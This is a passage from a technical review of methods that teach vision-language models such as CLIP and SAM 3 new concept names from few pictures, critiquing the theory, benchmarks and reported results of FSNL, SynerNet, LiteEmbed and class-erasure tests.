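The Pokémon result shows that typed OOP names can carry substantial information. A random one-to-one assignment gets one name right on average, however long the list is. To reach 62.7% on 89 characters, ZSNL must recognise at least 56 of them, assuming each has about the same number of test pictures. The text features of the typed names must therefore have guided most of the matches. This is plausible because many Pokémon names hint at what the character looks like. Tadbulb resembles a tadpole with a light bulb for a tail, and Fidough is a dog made of dough. Some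 names, such as "Iron Thorns", consist entirely of ordinary words.

ZSNL's gains were larger on the LAION-5B version of the benchmark, where accuracy rose from 34.3% to 70.7% on plants and from 32.2% to 59.8% on insects. But the shorter lists in that version leave fewer ways to match a group with the wrong name, so the larger gains are not evidence that the method improves with more pretraining data.

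### What the theory proves

Chen and colleagues support name learning with an upper bound on the error after learning names and a mathematical argument that context tuning and adapters can fail on OOP names.

In its most useful form, which appears as a step in the proof, the bound is

$$R\le \hat R_{\text{IP}}+\hat R_{\text{OOP}}+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\gamma(D_{\text{IP}},D_{\text{OOP}})+C+S$$

Here R is the expected loss of the frozen encoders with learned names, over both IP and OOP concepts. The first two terms on the right are the training losses on the two groups. The third, γ, measures how much the distributions of IP and OOP examples differ. C grows with the flexibility of the trained components, and S shrinks with the number of training examples. Chen and colleagues state the final result for ideal encoders trained on all concepts and add two terms for the distance between those encoders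 and the real ones.

Learning names lowers the second term and leaves the first unchanged. The bound loosens as γ grows, so it guarantees little for concepts unlike anything in the pretraining data, however well the names fit their training pictures. This is a sensible qualitative point, but Chen and colleagues do not estimate γ for any domain, and the results don't clearly follow this pattern. FSNL does worst on animals, which appear in ordinary wildlife photographs, and much better on Pokémon characters that did not exist when the LAION-400M pictures were collected.

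An upper bound on error also cannot show that one method is better than another. A low bound guarantees a low error, but a method with a higher bound, or with none, may do just as well. Context tuning lowers the loss on OOP training pictures too, and the theory gives no matching lower bound on context tuning's error.

Several assumptions do not fit the experiments:

- The proof requires every picture in a batch to show a different concept. With four pictures per class, FSNL puts all the training pictures into one batch, so each picture's caption competes with three others that contain the same name.
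- S depends on the number of independent examples, and Chen and colleagues use it to justify context swapping. Swapping produces more sentences, but the number of independent pictures stays the same.
- The last step of the proof drops a factor for the range of the loss. At a temperature of 0.01, the loss on a single picture can in principle exceed 200, so the full bound would be far too loose to predict accuracy.

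The argument against context tuning and adapters concerns an IP name with embedding e<sub>1</sub> and an OOP name with embedding e<sub>2</sub>. It assumes that e<sub>2</sub> can start anywhere. The proof then places it right beside the IP name:

$$e_2=e_1+\frac{\varepsilon}{L}v,\qquad \lVert v\rVert=1$$

L limits how fast the text encoder's output can change with its input, so the two text features differ by at most L × ε/L = ε. For a small enough ε, every image scores nearly the same with either name. Context tuning doesn't change the names, and an image adapter changes both scores together, so neither method can reliably separate the concepts.

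This proves that a bad starting point exists, but not that real names have one. A typed OOP name consists of fragments or whole words whose embeddings pretraining has already adjusted. The same proof would work for two IP names if one of their embeddings could be moved freely, so it does not identify a weakness specific to OOP names.

The benchmark results provide evidence against the assumption that the names are nearly interchangeable. Typed OOP names score well above chance, and ZSNL matches most of the Pokémon with their typed names. CoOp raises OOP accuracy from 18.7% to 58.3% by changing only the context that all the names share, and no shared context could have separated nearly interchangeable names so well. FSNL's 19-point lead over CoOp is a better argument for learning the names than the proposition is.

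A newer theoretical paper, *Provable Cross-Modal Transfer of Hierarchical Concept Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2026), reaches a similar conclusion without choosing the starting point. It analyses a simplified model in which each concept has its own text embedding, with a penalty on large values, and proves that all concepts without captions have the same optimal embedding. During training, these concepts appear only as wrong answers for every picture, which pushes their embeddings in the same direction.

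In that model, the names of missing concepts would be interchangeable, and accuracy on the OOP lists would be about 1.5%, the same as random guessing. OpenCLIP's 18.7% is much higher because real names share words and fragments with names that occur in captions. The simplified model therefore describes an extreme case, and a coined name with uninformative fragments would come close to it.

### SynerNet: adding pictures to the text feature

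SynerNet, which Adineera and Kim presented in October 2026, keeps FSNL's learned names and swapped contexts. It also changes the text feature after the text encoder has produced it. If t is the text feature of a prompt with a learned name, SynerNet replaces it with

$$\tilde t=\lambda t+(1-\lambda)\,G([t;c]),\qquad 0\le\lambda\le 1$$

The vector c summarises the image features in the current batch, [t; c] joins the two vectors end to end, and G is a small trained network with two layers. A higher λ keeps the text feature closer to the original and gives the images less influence. Another small network estimates how difficult an image is and selects one of three ways to process its features. SynerNet also trains an ordinary classifier on the image features and adjusts the balance between the classifier's loss and the contrastive loss.

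The mixing has two drawbacks. Because c comes from the whole batch, the predicted class of a picture can depend on the other pictures in the batch, so Adineera and Kim advise keeping batches consistent when comparing methods. The network G also alters the text feature of any typed name that passes through it, so SynerNet loses the guarantee that typed names keep working as before.

Adineera and Kim derive a limit on how far the mixing can change a score. If u is the output of G, the cosine with any picture changes by at most

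$$\varepsilon=\frac{2(1-\lambda)\lVert u-t\rVert}{\lVert t\rVert}$$

and a picture keeps its class if the right name leads each rival by more than the sum of their two limits. In practice, this protects very little. With λ = 0.9 and a difference between u and t as long as t itself, ε is 0.2 for each name, so the lead would have to exceed 0.4. The leads that decide CLIP's classifications are often only a few hundredths. To protect a lead of 0.03 under the same conditions, λ would have to be above 0.99, which leaves almost no room for the pictures to correct a bad name.

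With 16 pictures per class, SynerNet averaged 74.35% over four domains (insects, landmarks, flowers and textures), compared with 72.45% for FSNL and 69.68% for CLIP-Adapter. It beat FSNL in all four domains at every number of training pictures tested, by about 2 points on average.

In a separate test on five domains, removing the learned names lowered SynerNet's average accuracy by 4.1 points, from 79.6% to 75.5%, the largest drop from removing any one component. This supports the use of learned names, but also shows that the other trained components can achieve most of the accuracy without them. Removing context swapping lowered accuracy by only 3.0 points, although it accounted for most of the improvement in FSNL's own ablation. SynerNet's extra components may partly compensate for its absence.

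### Can the SynerNet results be compared with FSNL's?

The FSNL scores in the SynerNet paper differ sharply from the method's original results. For insects with four pictures per class, Adineera and Kim list 39.7%, while Chen and colleagues report 65.0%. A possible reason appears in the next table, which gives accuracy in percent with four pictures per class.

| Method and domain | Chen and colleagues, OOP names only | Chen and colleagues, OOP and IP in one list | Adineera and Kim |
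|---|---|---|---|
| FSNL, insects | 65.0 | 39.7 | 39.7 |
| FSNL, landmarks | 95.6 | 92.5 | 92.5 |
| CLIP-Adapter, insects | 51.0 | 29.2 | 29.5 |
| CLIP-Adapter, landmarks | 92.0 | 85.1 | 85.2 |
| CoOp, insects | 47.2 | 26.4 | 26.6 |
| CoOp, landmarks | 85.2 | 80.1 | 80.1 |

The scores in the last column almost exactly match those for the combined list, so SynerNet's few-shot test probably mixes trained and untrained classes. *Bridging the Semantic Chasm* (Christoforos, Jenkins and colleagues, 2026), an earlier SynerNet paper, supports this, as it reports the same accuracy figures and states that the test pictures included both unfamiliar and previously seen concepts. If so, the comparison between SynerNet and FSNL may be fair, but SynerNet's scores can't be compared with FSNL's 77.7%, which covers only OOP names.

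SynerNet also uses a different benchmark, VISTA-Beyond, which has nine domains with the same subjects as LAION-Beyond and adds standard datasets of flowers, pets, textures, satellite images and human actions. Many of the added classes have common names, and Adineera and Kim do not claim that their "novel" concepts were missing from the pretraining data. Flowers and textures make up half of the four-domain average, so the 74.35% does not measure accuracy on missing names.

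SynerNet's counterpart to the ZSNL experiment adapts the model on 16 pictures per class and then hides the names at test time. SynerNet averages 46.7% over 14 domains, compared with 45.2% for ZSNL and 18.1% for unadapted OpenCLIP. The low OpenCLIP score makes both methods look very effective, but it comes largely from hiding the names. For the added datasets, Parashar and colleagues measured the accuracy of typed names with a smaller OpenCLIP model, ViT-B/32, trained on the same LAION-400M data:

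| Dataset | OpenCLIP, names hidden | SynerNet, names hidden | Smaller OpenCLIP, typed names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 9.9 | 49.2 | 68.0 |
| Pets | 18.7 | 71.1 | 86.7 |
| Textures | 14.5 | 44.6 | 54.5 |
| Satellite images | 22.3 | 89.9 | 51.5 |

The test sets may not be identical, but the differences in results are large. On flowers, pets and textures, typing the names works better than hiding them and adapting the model. SynerNet beats the typed names only on satellite images. The experiment therefore shows how well a method can replace a deliberately withheld name, which is a different problem from handling a name the text encoder doesn't know.

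There is also less evidence for this design than the number of papers suggests. *From Seen to Unseen* (Xu, Wagner and Boiten, 2026) describes a system called MACL with the same four-part structure. In all 14 domains of the test with hidden names, its scores for OpenCLIP, TransCLIP and ZSNL are exactly 0.2 points below those in the SynerNet papers, and MACL's score is exactly 0.3 points below SynerNet's. All 45 accuracy figures in the component test also differ by exactly 0.3 points.

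Separate training runs would produce differences that vary across domains, but the offsets here are constant. The three papers therefore can't count as independent confirmations, and the constant offsets are also a reason to treat the numbers with caution. SynerNet's lead of 1.9 points over FSNL is small enough to need a replication, particularly since Adineera and Kim used three random seeds but don't report how much the results varied between them.

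## LiteEmbed: keeping learned names distinct and meaningful

FSNL learns all the missing names together, so each name competes with the others during training. In LiteEmbed, Agarwal and colleagues consider a user who adds one class at a time from about four pictures and doesn't keep the pictures of earlier classes. Four pictures of a sweet don't show which other sweets look like it, so a name learned from them alone can fail as soon as the user adds a similar class. LiteEmbed gets that information from a language model.

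### A perfect name that stopped working

The example is anarsa, the Indian sweet that CLIP never recognises by its typed name. Agarwal and colleagues first learned a token embedding for it by maximising the average similarity between its text feature w and the image features f<sub>1</sub>, …, f<sub>N</sub> of the example pictures:

$$L_{\text{align}}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos(f_i,w)$$

With this name, accuracy on pictures of anarsa rose from 0% to 100%. They then learned a name for malapua, another round, golden-brown sweet, in the same way. Accuracy on anarsa fell to 30%, although its embedding had not changed. They call this **discriminative collapse**. The learned names of similar classes end up with nearly the same text feature, so the model can no longer tell the classes apart.

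The loss makes this likely. Because all features have length 1, the average cosine equals the dot product of w with the average image feature, so the ideal name points in the same direction as its class's average image feature. If two sweets have nearly identical average image features, their ideal names will be nearly identical too, and nothing in the loss pushes them apart.

The second problem is **semantic drift**, in which a learned name moves away from the names of related things. For example, the nearest neighbours of the typed name "anarsa" were other Indian sweets, such as ariselu and imarti. The learned name's nearest neighbours were kachori and aloo tikki, savoury snacks that look similar to anarsa. The name's highest similarity to any typed name's text feature fell from about 0.93 to 0.29 after learning.

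This drop is less serious than it looks, because CLIP's text and image features lie in different regions of the common space. Even a picture and its correct typed name have an average cosine of only 0.28 on this dataset. Training a name to match pictures moves it into the image region, where a cosine of 0.29 with the typed name is about average. The change from sweets to savoury snacks is clearer evidence that the name lost some of its meaning.

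The 100% accuracy counts only pictures of anarsa, so it does not include errors where other sweets are labeled as anarsa. The model would probably make this mistake with other round sweets, because names trained with this loss have an average similarity of 0.65 to their own pictures, far above the level of typed names.

### Coarse and fine directions

A good name for anarsa should stay close to "Indian sweet" and away from "malapua". These aims conflict if the name can only move closer to both or further from both. LiteEmbed separates the two aims with principal component analysis (PCA). The first principal component of a set of points is the direction in which they are most spread out. Each later component is the direction with the most remaining spread at right angles to all the earlier ones.

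As an invented example, suppose that four names have these positions along two components:

| Name | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|
| Labrador retriever | 5 | 1 |
| Golden retriever | 5 | −1 |
| SUV | −5 | 1 |
| Hatchback | −5 | −1 |

The first component separates dogs from cars, and the second separates similar things within each group. Moving "golden retriever" from −1 to −2 on the second component takes it further from "Labrador retriever" while its first component still marks it as a dog.

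Agarwal and colleagues looked for this pattern in CLIP's text features for 75 classes of dogs, cats, vehicles, food and buildings. On the first component, classes from different categories were on average 5.02 times as far apart as classes from the same category. On components two to five, the average ratio was 1.62. The first component is therefore the coarsest, but the later ones still separate categories more than they separate members of a category. This is expected, because the centres of five categories can differ in up to four independent directions.

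LiteEmbed also applies PCA to a much narrower set of names than this test did. For anarsa, the set contains only food words. The first component for this set might separate general words like "dessert" from the names of particular sweets, but the test on dogs and buildings is weak evidence either way.

### Building the lists and training the name

For each new class, LiteEmbed works as follows:

1. **List related concepts.** A language model suggests broader terms, such as "Indian sweet", "dessert" and "snack". These form the coarse set C.
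2. **List similar classes.** The language model also suggests classes that look similar. CLIP compares their typed names with the example pictures and keeps those with high similarity. These form the fine set F.
3. **Find the directions.** PCA on the text features of both sets gives the coarse directions U<sub>c</sub>, with the most spread, and the remaining fine directions U<sub>f</sub>.
4. **Train the embedding.** Both encoders stay frozen, and only the new token embedding changes.

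The training adds two losses to the alignment loss. The coarse loss keeps the new name near the related concepts along the coarse directions:

$$L_{\text{coarse}}=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{p\in C}\left[1-\cos(U_c^{\top}w,\;U_c^{\top}w_p)\right]$$

The fine loss pushes it away from the similar classes along the fine directions:

$$L_{\text{fine}}=\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{n\in F}\cos(U_f^{\top}w,\;U_f^{\top}w_n)$$

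Here w<sub>p</sub> and w<sub>n</sub> are text features of typed names, and multiplying by U<sup>⊤</sup> keeps only a feature's positions along the chosen directions. The total loss is L<sub>align</sub> + λ<sub>1</sub>L<sub>coarse</sub> + λ<sub>2</sub>L<sub>fine</sub>, where λ<sub>1</sub> and λ<sub>2</sub> weight the coarse and fine terms. Agarwal and colleagues call the method "training-free" because the encoders do not change, but the optimisation runs for 5,000 steps.

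The supplement describes only the first component as coarse, so the coarse loss would compare text features that have each been reduced to a single number. The cosine of two single numbers is 1 if they have the same sign and −1 if they do not, so small changes in the learned name would leave the loss unchanged and it could not guide the training. Yet the coarse loss has a clear effect in the experiments, so the code presumably uses more coarse directions or a different measure of similarity.

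Like the synonym filter in REAL-Prompt, the filter in step 2 relies on typed names whose embeddings may be badly placed. If CLIP represents "malapua" as poorly as "anarsa", the word will have low similarity to the pictures, and the filter may discard the class that most needs to be kept apart.

With all three losses, the text features of anarsa and malapua no longer overlap in a two-dimensional plot, and the nearest neighbours of malapua are again Indian sweets. The results on all 80 dishes are better evidence, because such plots distort distances and Agarwal and colleagues do not give the new accuracy for this pair.

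### Why the closest match is not the best name

The next table shows what each loss contributes on the 80 dishes. Similarity is the average cosine between a class's text feature and its pictures.

| Names | Accuracy, % | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Typed | 39.1 | 0.28 |
| Learned with the alignment loss | 45.3 | 0.65 |
| With the coarse loss added | 52.6 | 0.48 |
| With the fine loss added as well | 69.1 | 0.39 |

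The names that match their pictures most closely are only 6 points more accurate than typed names. Each further loss term added to the training lowers the similarity and raises the accuracy. This is because classification depends on the differences between similarities. A name that scores 0.39 on its own pictures works well if every other name scores 0.35 or less on them. Even a score of 0.65 fails if a neighbour's name scores 0.66.

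Another experiment used the average image feature of four pictures as the class vector, with no text. A learned name that fully minimized the alignment loss would point in the same direction as this average. Accuracy on the 80 dishes was only 26.9%, well below that of typed names. This may be partly because an average of four pictures is imprecise, but the learned names evidently benefited from not matching it perfectly.

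The fine loss contributes the most, 16.5 points, but the ablation does not show whether this loss needs PCA. Agarwal and colleagues could have applied the same loss to whole text features. They could also have used the cross-entropy loss of Parisot and colleagues, but that loss needs pictures of several classes at once. Such pictures are available in the standard few-shot test, but not when classes arrive one by one.

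### Results on eight datasets

In the main comparison, every method receives four pictures per class for all classes at once and uses CLIP ViT-B/16. Accuracies are in percent. TIP-Adapter-F stores the features of the training pictures and compares new pictures with them.

| Dataset | Classes | Typed names | CoOp | TIP-Adapter-F | LiteEmbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian food | 80 | 39.1 | 53.3 | 52.3 | 69.1 |
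| Korean celebrities | 50 | 27.9 | 52.6 | 40.2 | 60.6 |
| Indian singers | 50 | 27.7 | 55.2 | 39.0 | 58.9 |
| Indian actors | 50 | 21.6 | 43.2 | 33.0 | 56.9 |
| Game characters | 65 | 23.2 | 56.5 | 40.8 | 68.9 |
| Fashion outfits | 55 | 7.6 | 30.7 | 11.1 | 45.4 |
| TV100 | 60 | 2.6 | 1.1 | 8.5 | 35.7 |
| Landmarks | 35 | 35.6 | 58.2 | 57.9 | 74.3 |
| Average | | 23.2 | 44.0 | 35.4 | 58.7 |

LiteEmbed is the most accurate method on every dataset. Its lead over CoOp, the second most accurate method on average, ranges from 4 points on Indian singers to 35 on TV100. CoOp learns the template but keeps the typed names, so this agrees with the results on LAION-Beyond, where learning names also worked better than learning the template.

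The comparison includes neither FSNL nor the method of Parisot and colleagues, so it does not show that LiteEmbed is the best way to learn a name. The closest substitute for these methods is the version trained with the alignment loss alone, which is weaker than both because it never compares one class with another.

LiteEmbed's advantage is largest with one or two pictures per class, when it is 25 to 35 points ahead of the other methods tested on Indian actors. LiteEmbed can probably work with fewer pictures than the method of Parisot and colleagues because the language model's lists supply information missing from the pictures.

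A larger encoder improves learned names more than typed ones. Replacing ViT-B/32 with ViT-L/14 raises the average over the eight datasets from 21.6% to 27.1% for typed names and from 54.9% to 62.9% for LiteEmbed's learned names.

### How new are the classes?

*TV100* (Zhou, Qi and colleagues, 2024) presents a dataset of the same name, made up of images from television series. The researchers gathered pictures of about 800 series released after 2021. Some were familiar despite their release date, such as "The Snoopy Show", so the researchers ranked the series by CLIP's accuracy with typed names and kept the 100 with the lowest accuracy. The very low score for typed names is therefore partly a result of this selection, and is not evidence that CLIP fails on new series in general.

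The pictures can be classified despite the low score. Fine-tuning CLIP on them greatly improved its accuracy, and using the average image features of four pictures gave 17.5% accuracy in tests by Agarwal and colleagues. The competing methods' results are therefore suspicious. With 60 classes, random guessing would be right about 1.7% of the time, yet CoOp, trained on four labelled pictures per class, scored 1.1%, and CLIP-Adapter scored 0.7%. Labelled pictures should have helped at least a little, so something may have gone wrong when these baselines were trained. Without TV100, LiteEmbed's average lead over CoOp is about 12 points instead of 15.

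The datasets of singers, actors, game characters, outfits and landmarks form a new benchmark called NOVA. Agarwal and colleagues asked a language model for classes that "emerged or gained significant prominence after 2023", then downloaded 50 pictures of each from Bing. CLIP's training captions are unpublished, so the team could not search them for the names. Some names may not be new to CLIP; for example, an actor who became famous in 2023 may have appeared in captioned photographs years earlier. Given typed names, CLIP identifies 28% of the singers' pictures, compared with 2% for guessing, so it had probably learned some of the names already. Unlike LAION-Beyond, which uses names that a search did not find, NOVA therefore tests names that are only likely to be rare.

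The language model can also be a weak point, because it needs information about a class, or at least about what kind of thing it is, to suggest related and similar classes. A product released last week may be missing from the language model's training data as well as CLIP's, though a user could write the lists by hand.

### Adding names one at a time

Agarwal and colleagues also tested LiteEmbed in the situation they designed it for. Each step adds one class with four pictures, and the model must then choose among all the classes added so far. Over five random class orders, LiteEmbed finished an average of about 32 points above ENGINE, a method made for adding classes to CLIP in steps.

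CoOp forgot almost everything it had learned. At each step it trained on pictures of only one class, so it could lower its loss by changing the shared context to favour the newest name. It did much better in the two-stage experiment by Parisot and colleagues, where each stage contained half of the classes.

LiteEmbed leaves earlier names unchanged, so its accuracy can fall only because each new name adds another possible wrong answer, as happened with anarsa and malapua. The reported drops in accuracy were small.

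This is a little surprising, because the fine loss pushes a new name away from the typed names of similar classes, not from the names already learned for them. If the learned name for anarsa is far from the typed word "anarsa", pushing malapua away from the typed word may not keep the two learned names apart. The coarse loss may help by keeping every learned name close to related typed names, so that the typed names better indicate where the learned ones are.

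### Search, segmentation and detection

Many other systems use CLIP's text encoder, and a learned name can replace a typed one in these systems without retraining. Agarwal and colleagues tested this in three settings.

The image-search test used each of the 80 Indian dishes as a query and measured the share of the first five results that were correct. This share rose from 26.2% with typed names to 68.7% with learned names. For the 20 dishes that CLIP represented worst, it rose from 13.3% to 93.6%, which implies about 60% for the other 60 dishes. These 20 dishes ended up with the best results, so their pictures must have been fairly easy to tell apart. However, the supplement reports 52.0% for typed names on the same dataset. If that figure is correct, the overall gain was 17 points instead of 42.

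**Segmentation.** CLIPSeg marks the pixels in a picture that match a text prompt. It marked nothing for 23 of the 80 Indian dishes when given typed names, but marked something for every dish when given learned names. This does not show that it marked the right area, because the dataset has no correct outlines. UECFood100, a dataset of mostly Japanese dishes, does have them, and there learned names raised the intersection over union (IoU) from 0.43 to 0.71. IoU is the overlap between the marked and true areas divided by the total area the two cover.

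With YOLO-World, a fast open-vocabulary detector, LiteEmbed raised average IoU on UECFood100 from 0.37 to 0.72. Average IoU measures how well the boxes fit, but it reflects false alarms less than average precision does.

UECFood100 includes everyday foods such as toast, miso soup and green salad, so some of the gain may come from fitting familiar names to the dataset's style rather than from adding names the encoder lacks.

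A learned name is also less portable than a typed word. The main experiments use the text encoder of CLIP ViT-B/16, while YOLO-World uses that of ViT-B/32. Token embeddings don't mean the same thing in the two encoders, so names must be learned separately for each.

### Learned concepts in SAM 3

Newer segmentation models depend less on CLIP. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) presents a model from Meta that outlines every object matching a short phrase such as "yellow school bus". Its high-quality training data contains 4 million different phrases. The text encoder outputs a series of vectors, which attention layers use to adjust the image features before the model predicts the outlines. The model does not compare a single text feature with a single image feature. A separate presence score estimates whether the described object is in the picture.

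Names remain a weak point even after training on so many phrases. In *TAG*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) show a cushion that SAM 3 outlined almost perfectly but labelled as a pillow. When they kept SAM 3's outlines on ADE20K, a dataset of everyday scenes, and supplied the correct categories, mean IoU rose by 47.2 points. When they supplied perfect outlines and kept SAM 3's category scores, accuracy on that dataset fell. They attribute the errors to text features that lie too close to a neighbouring class or too far from their own, and correct those features with an adapter instead of new names.

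Other researchers learn a new input for each concept. In the simplest version, *Mask to Concept*, Zhou, Zhai and colleagues (2026) keep SAM 3 frozen and add one vector to the text encoder's output. They train the vector on a few medical images with correct outlines. With one example, they reached a Dice score, another measure of overlap, of 76.3 out of 100 on intestinal polyps, compared with 72.1 for the best competing method. Their comparison leaves out SAM 3 with a typed name, so it does not show how much the learned vector improves on the word "polyp".

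Nie, Xing and colleagues (2026) make that comparison in *From Visual Matching to Textual Conditioning*. They learn one set of vectors before SAM 3's text encoder and another after it, then mix the two in different proportions at each layer of the decoder. They train about 12,000 numbers per category. The table gives mean IoU in percent with one example picture.

| Dataset | Typed names | Learned vectors | Full method |
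|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 10.2 | 54.9 | 64.1 |
| Chest X-rays | 24.4 | 89.3 | 90.5 |
| Satellite images | 21.5 | 23.8 | 51.8 |
| Underwater scenes | 16.1 | 54.4 | 63.2 |

The full method adds the layer-by-layer mixing and extra training of SAM 3's confidence scores. On satellite images, the learned vectors were of little use without these additions.

Nie and colleagues use vectors both before and after the text encoder because each position has a drawback. A vector that passes through the encoder stays tied to what the encoder learned about language, which limits what it can express. Adding the vector afterwards lets it fit the pictures more freely, but removes that tie. Ruis and colleagues showed the risk of this with the detector GLIP. They trained a replacement for the word "aerial" on three drone pictures in which only cars had labels, then used it to search for people. The version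 placed after the text encoder mostly found cars, because "aerial" had picked up information about cars. The version placed before the encoder found most of the people.

These SAM 3 experiments by Nie and colleagues provide little evidence about discriminative collapse, because every test picture contains the category in question and the model looks for one category at a time. A learned concept that also responds to similar objects in other pictures would not score lower.

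*Taming SAM3 in the Wild* (Pei, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces ConceptBank, a method tested on the harder task of outlining many classes in the same picture. A language model rewrites each class name in several ways. Without training any vectors, ConceptBank tries each version on labelled example pictures and averages the text vectors that produce the best outlines. It selects versions by their outlines because two phrases with similar text features can produce very different ones, which is another reason not to judge a name by similarity alone. Mean IoU on four sets of aerial images rose from 39.1% to 52.1%, compared with only 42.2% when the rewritten names were added without this selection. However, ConceptBank draws its examples, with correct outlines, from the whole training split of each dataset, so it needs far more labelled data than LiteEmbed, which uses four pictures per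 class.

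## Testing adaptation after erasing the classes from CLIP

FSNL and LiteEmbed were designed for names that are rare or missing in the training captions. Most adaptation methods have only been tested on datasets of flowers, pets, cars and other things that CLIP already recognises. Kravets, Chen and Namboodiri (2025) argue in *Rethinking Few Shot CLIP Benchmarks* that such tests are a poor measure of learning new classes, because a method can score well by bringing out what the model has already learned. On the seven datasets they use, typed names alone average 62.3%, and CoOp raises this to 78.5% with 16 pictures per class.

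A fair test of learning would use classes absent from CLIP's training data, but nobody can identify these with certainty because OpenAI keeps that data private. Kravets and colleagues therefore took familiar classes and tried to erase them from the model before adapting it.

### How the erasure works

They adapted Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD), which Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023), in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, developed to remove chosen training data from a classifier without retraining it. For CLIP, the procedure has four steps:

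1. **Find the weights that matter for the target classes.** CLIP classifies pictures of these classes by their typed names. For each weight, the procedure averages the squared gradient of the loss, a quantity called the Fisher information. A high value means that a small change in the weight would strongly affect the result.
2. **Repeat this on data to keep.** When the target is flowers, for example, the retained datasets show dogs, birds and everyday objects.
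3. **Shrink the specialised weights.** These are the weights that matter much more for the target classes than for the retained ones.
4. **Check the rest of the model.** Kravets and colleagues measured accuracy on five further datasets (food, satellite images, textures, scenes and plant diseases) that played no part in the first three steps.

If F<sub>i</sub><sup>target</sup> and F<sub>i</sub><sup>keep</sup> are the two Fisher values of weight θ<sub>i</sub>, the third step is

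$$\theta_i\leftarrow\beta_i\theta_i\quad\text{if }F_i^{\text{target}}>\alpha F_i^{\text{keep}},\qquad \beta_i=\min\left(\frac{\lambda F_i^{\text{keep}}}{F_i^{\text{target}}},\,1\right)$$

All other weights stay the same. The setting α determines how specialised a weight must be before it shrinks, and λ determines how much it shrinks. In an invented example, α = 10, λ = 1, and a weight has Fisher values of 50 for the target classes and 2 for the retained ones. Since 50 is more than 10 × 2, the rule multiplies the weight by 2/50 = 0.04.

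Foster and colleagues explain that they shrink weights in proportion instead of setting them all to zero because a cut-off would treat a weight just above the threshold the same as one that serves only the target classes. A low threshold would then damage the rest of the model, and a high one would leave too much knowledge of the target classes.

Kravets and colleagues erased one dataset at a time. Average accuracy with typed names fell from 62.3% to 3.5% on the erased datasets, while the model lost only about 0.6% to 3.2% of its accuracy on the five check datasets. The alternatives they tried were less selective. One, SalUn, removed the target classes completely, but the model also lost 36% of its other knowledge.

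### Thirteen methods on the erased models

The next table gives average accuracy in percent over the seven datasets, with 16 training pictures per class. CLIP-LoRA trains small additions to the weight matrices inside the encoders. TaskRes adds a trained vector to the text feature of each class.

| Method | What it trains | Original CLIP | After erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed names | Nothing | 62.3 | 3.5 |
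| CoOp | Shared context | 78.5 | 22.0 |
| CoCoOp | Context adjusted to each picture | 70.2 | 11.2 |
| KgCoOp | Shared context, held near CLIP's text features | 72.6 | 10.9 |
| PromptSRC | Vectors in both encoders | 81.4 | 29.2 |
| CLIP-Adapter | Layers after the encoder | 69.0 | 6.0 |
| CLIP-LoRA | Additions to encoder weights | 82.5 | 30.4 |
| TaskRes | One vector per class | 69.5 | 20.9 |
| SEP | Vectors in both encoders | 82.3 | 30.3 |
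| SEPRES | SEP plus one vector per class | 82.3 | 76.9 |

The other five of the 13 existing methods scored between 15% and 26% after erasure. CoOp's score, averaged over 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 pictures per class, fell from 71.4% to about 15%.

SEPRES, Kravets and colleagues' own method, is no better than SEP or CLIP-LoRA on the original CLIP, but it is more than 45 points ahead of both after erasure. When they erased the classes more aggressively, so that the model lost half of its general knowledge, SEPRES still averaged 42.6% across all the numbers of pictures tested, compared with 7.0% for CoOp.

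### What the extra vectors do

SEP, on which SEPRES builds, adds trained vectors to the inputs of both encoders. At each layer, it replaces them with mixtures of the frozen encoder's own most active vectors. Kravets and colleagues argue that this ties SEP too closely to what CLIP already represents. SEPRES therefore adds a free vector y<sub>i</sub> to the text feature of each class, after the text encoder:

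$$\tilde w_i=w_i^{\text{SEP}}+\alpha\,y_i$$

Here α is a scaling constant (0.1 worked best), and y<sub>i</sub> starts at zero. Like the weights of a linear probe, y<sub>i</sub> can move a class to a position the text encoder could not produce, but a user can't put y<sub>i</sub> into a new sentence.

The results on individual datasets suggest a more specific reason why these vectors help so much. On Caltech101, normally the easiest of the seven datasets, CoOp, PromptSRC, CLIP-LoRA and SEP reach only 17% to 18% with 16 pictures per class, and SEP had already reached 17% with four. On flowers, the four methods reach 48% to 50%. Such different methods are unlikely to stop at the same level unless they share an obstacle.

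The update rule may create an obstacle that Kravets and colleagues do not discuss. A token embedding affects the loss only if the token occurs in a class name. "Accordion" is a class name in Caltech101 but appears in none of the class names retained with it, so its embedding has F<sup>keep</sup> = 0, which makes β zero and erases the embedding completely. The same happens to "anchor" and many other names. If two names have the same number of tokens and the rule has set all of their embeddings to zero, the text encoder receives identical inputs for both.

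Giving each class its own vector can separate two such names, but a shared context, an image adapter or a change to the encoder's weights cannot, however many training pictures there are.

The aircraft results fit this explanation. Names such as "707-320" consist mostly of digits, which CLIP's tokenizer treats as separate tokens. The retained car names include model years, so the erasure should have preserved the digit embeddings. CLIP-LoRA and SEP both reached 46% on aircraft, close to SEPRES at 48%. The explanation assumes that the erasure covered the token embeddings, as the formula implies. Counting how many text features became identical would test the explanation.

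TaskRes also has separate vectors but reached only 20.9%, so separate vectors are evidently not enough by themselves. Poor image features are unlikely to be the main reason for its low score. When the erasure removed a quarter of the model's general knowledge, TaskRes's average over all numbers of pictures rose from 9.4% to 12.6%, and the extra damage can hardly have improved the features. Its training may move the vectors too little from a bad starting point.

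The ablation of SEPRES is inconclusive. It lists 21.5% for the class vectors alone and 11.5% for SEP alone, but these labels are probably swapped, because 21.5% is SEP's average in the full results. Either way, the combination reaches 56.4%, far more than either part alone.

### Comparison with models that never saw the classes

To check whether an erased model behaves like one that never learned the classes, Kravets and colleagues trained small CLIP models from scratch on ImageNet, with template sentences as captions. They trained some models without any dogs, birds or vehicles. They trained the others on all the classes and then erased one of these groups. The table shows percent accuracy on the missing classes, averaged over the three groups, with 16 pictures per class.

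| Method | Never trained on the classes | Trained on them, then erased |
|---|---|---|
| CoOp | 4.3 | 6.0 |
| CLIP-Adapter | 7.8 | 7.9 |
| CLIP-LoRA | 13.6 | 15.4 |
| SEP | 17.3 | 15.3 |
| TaskRes | 8.8 | 16.4 |
| SEPRES | 24.0 | 41.8 |

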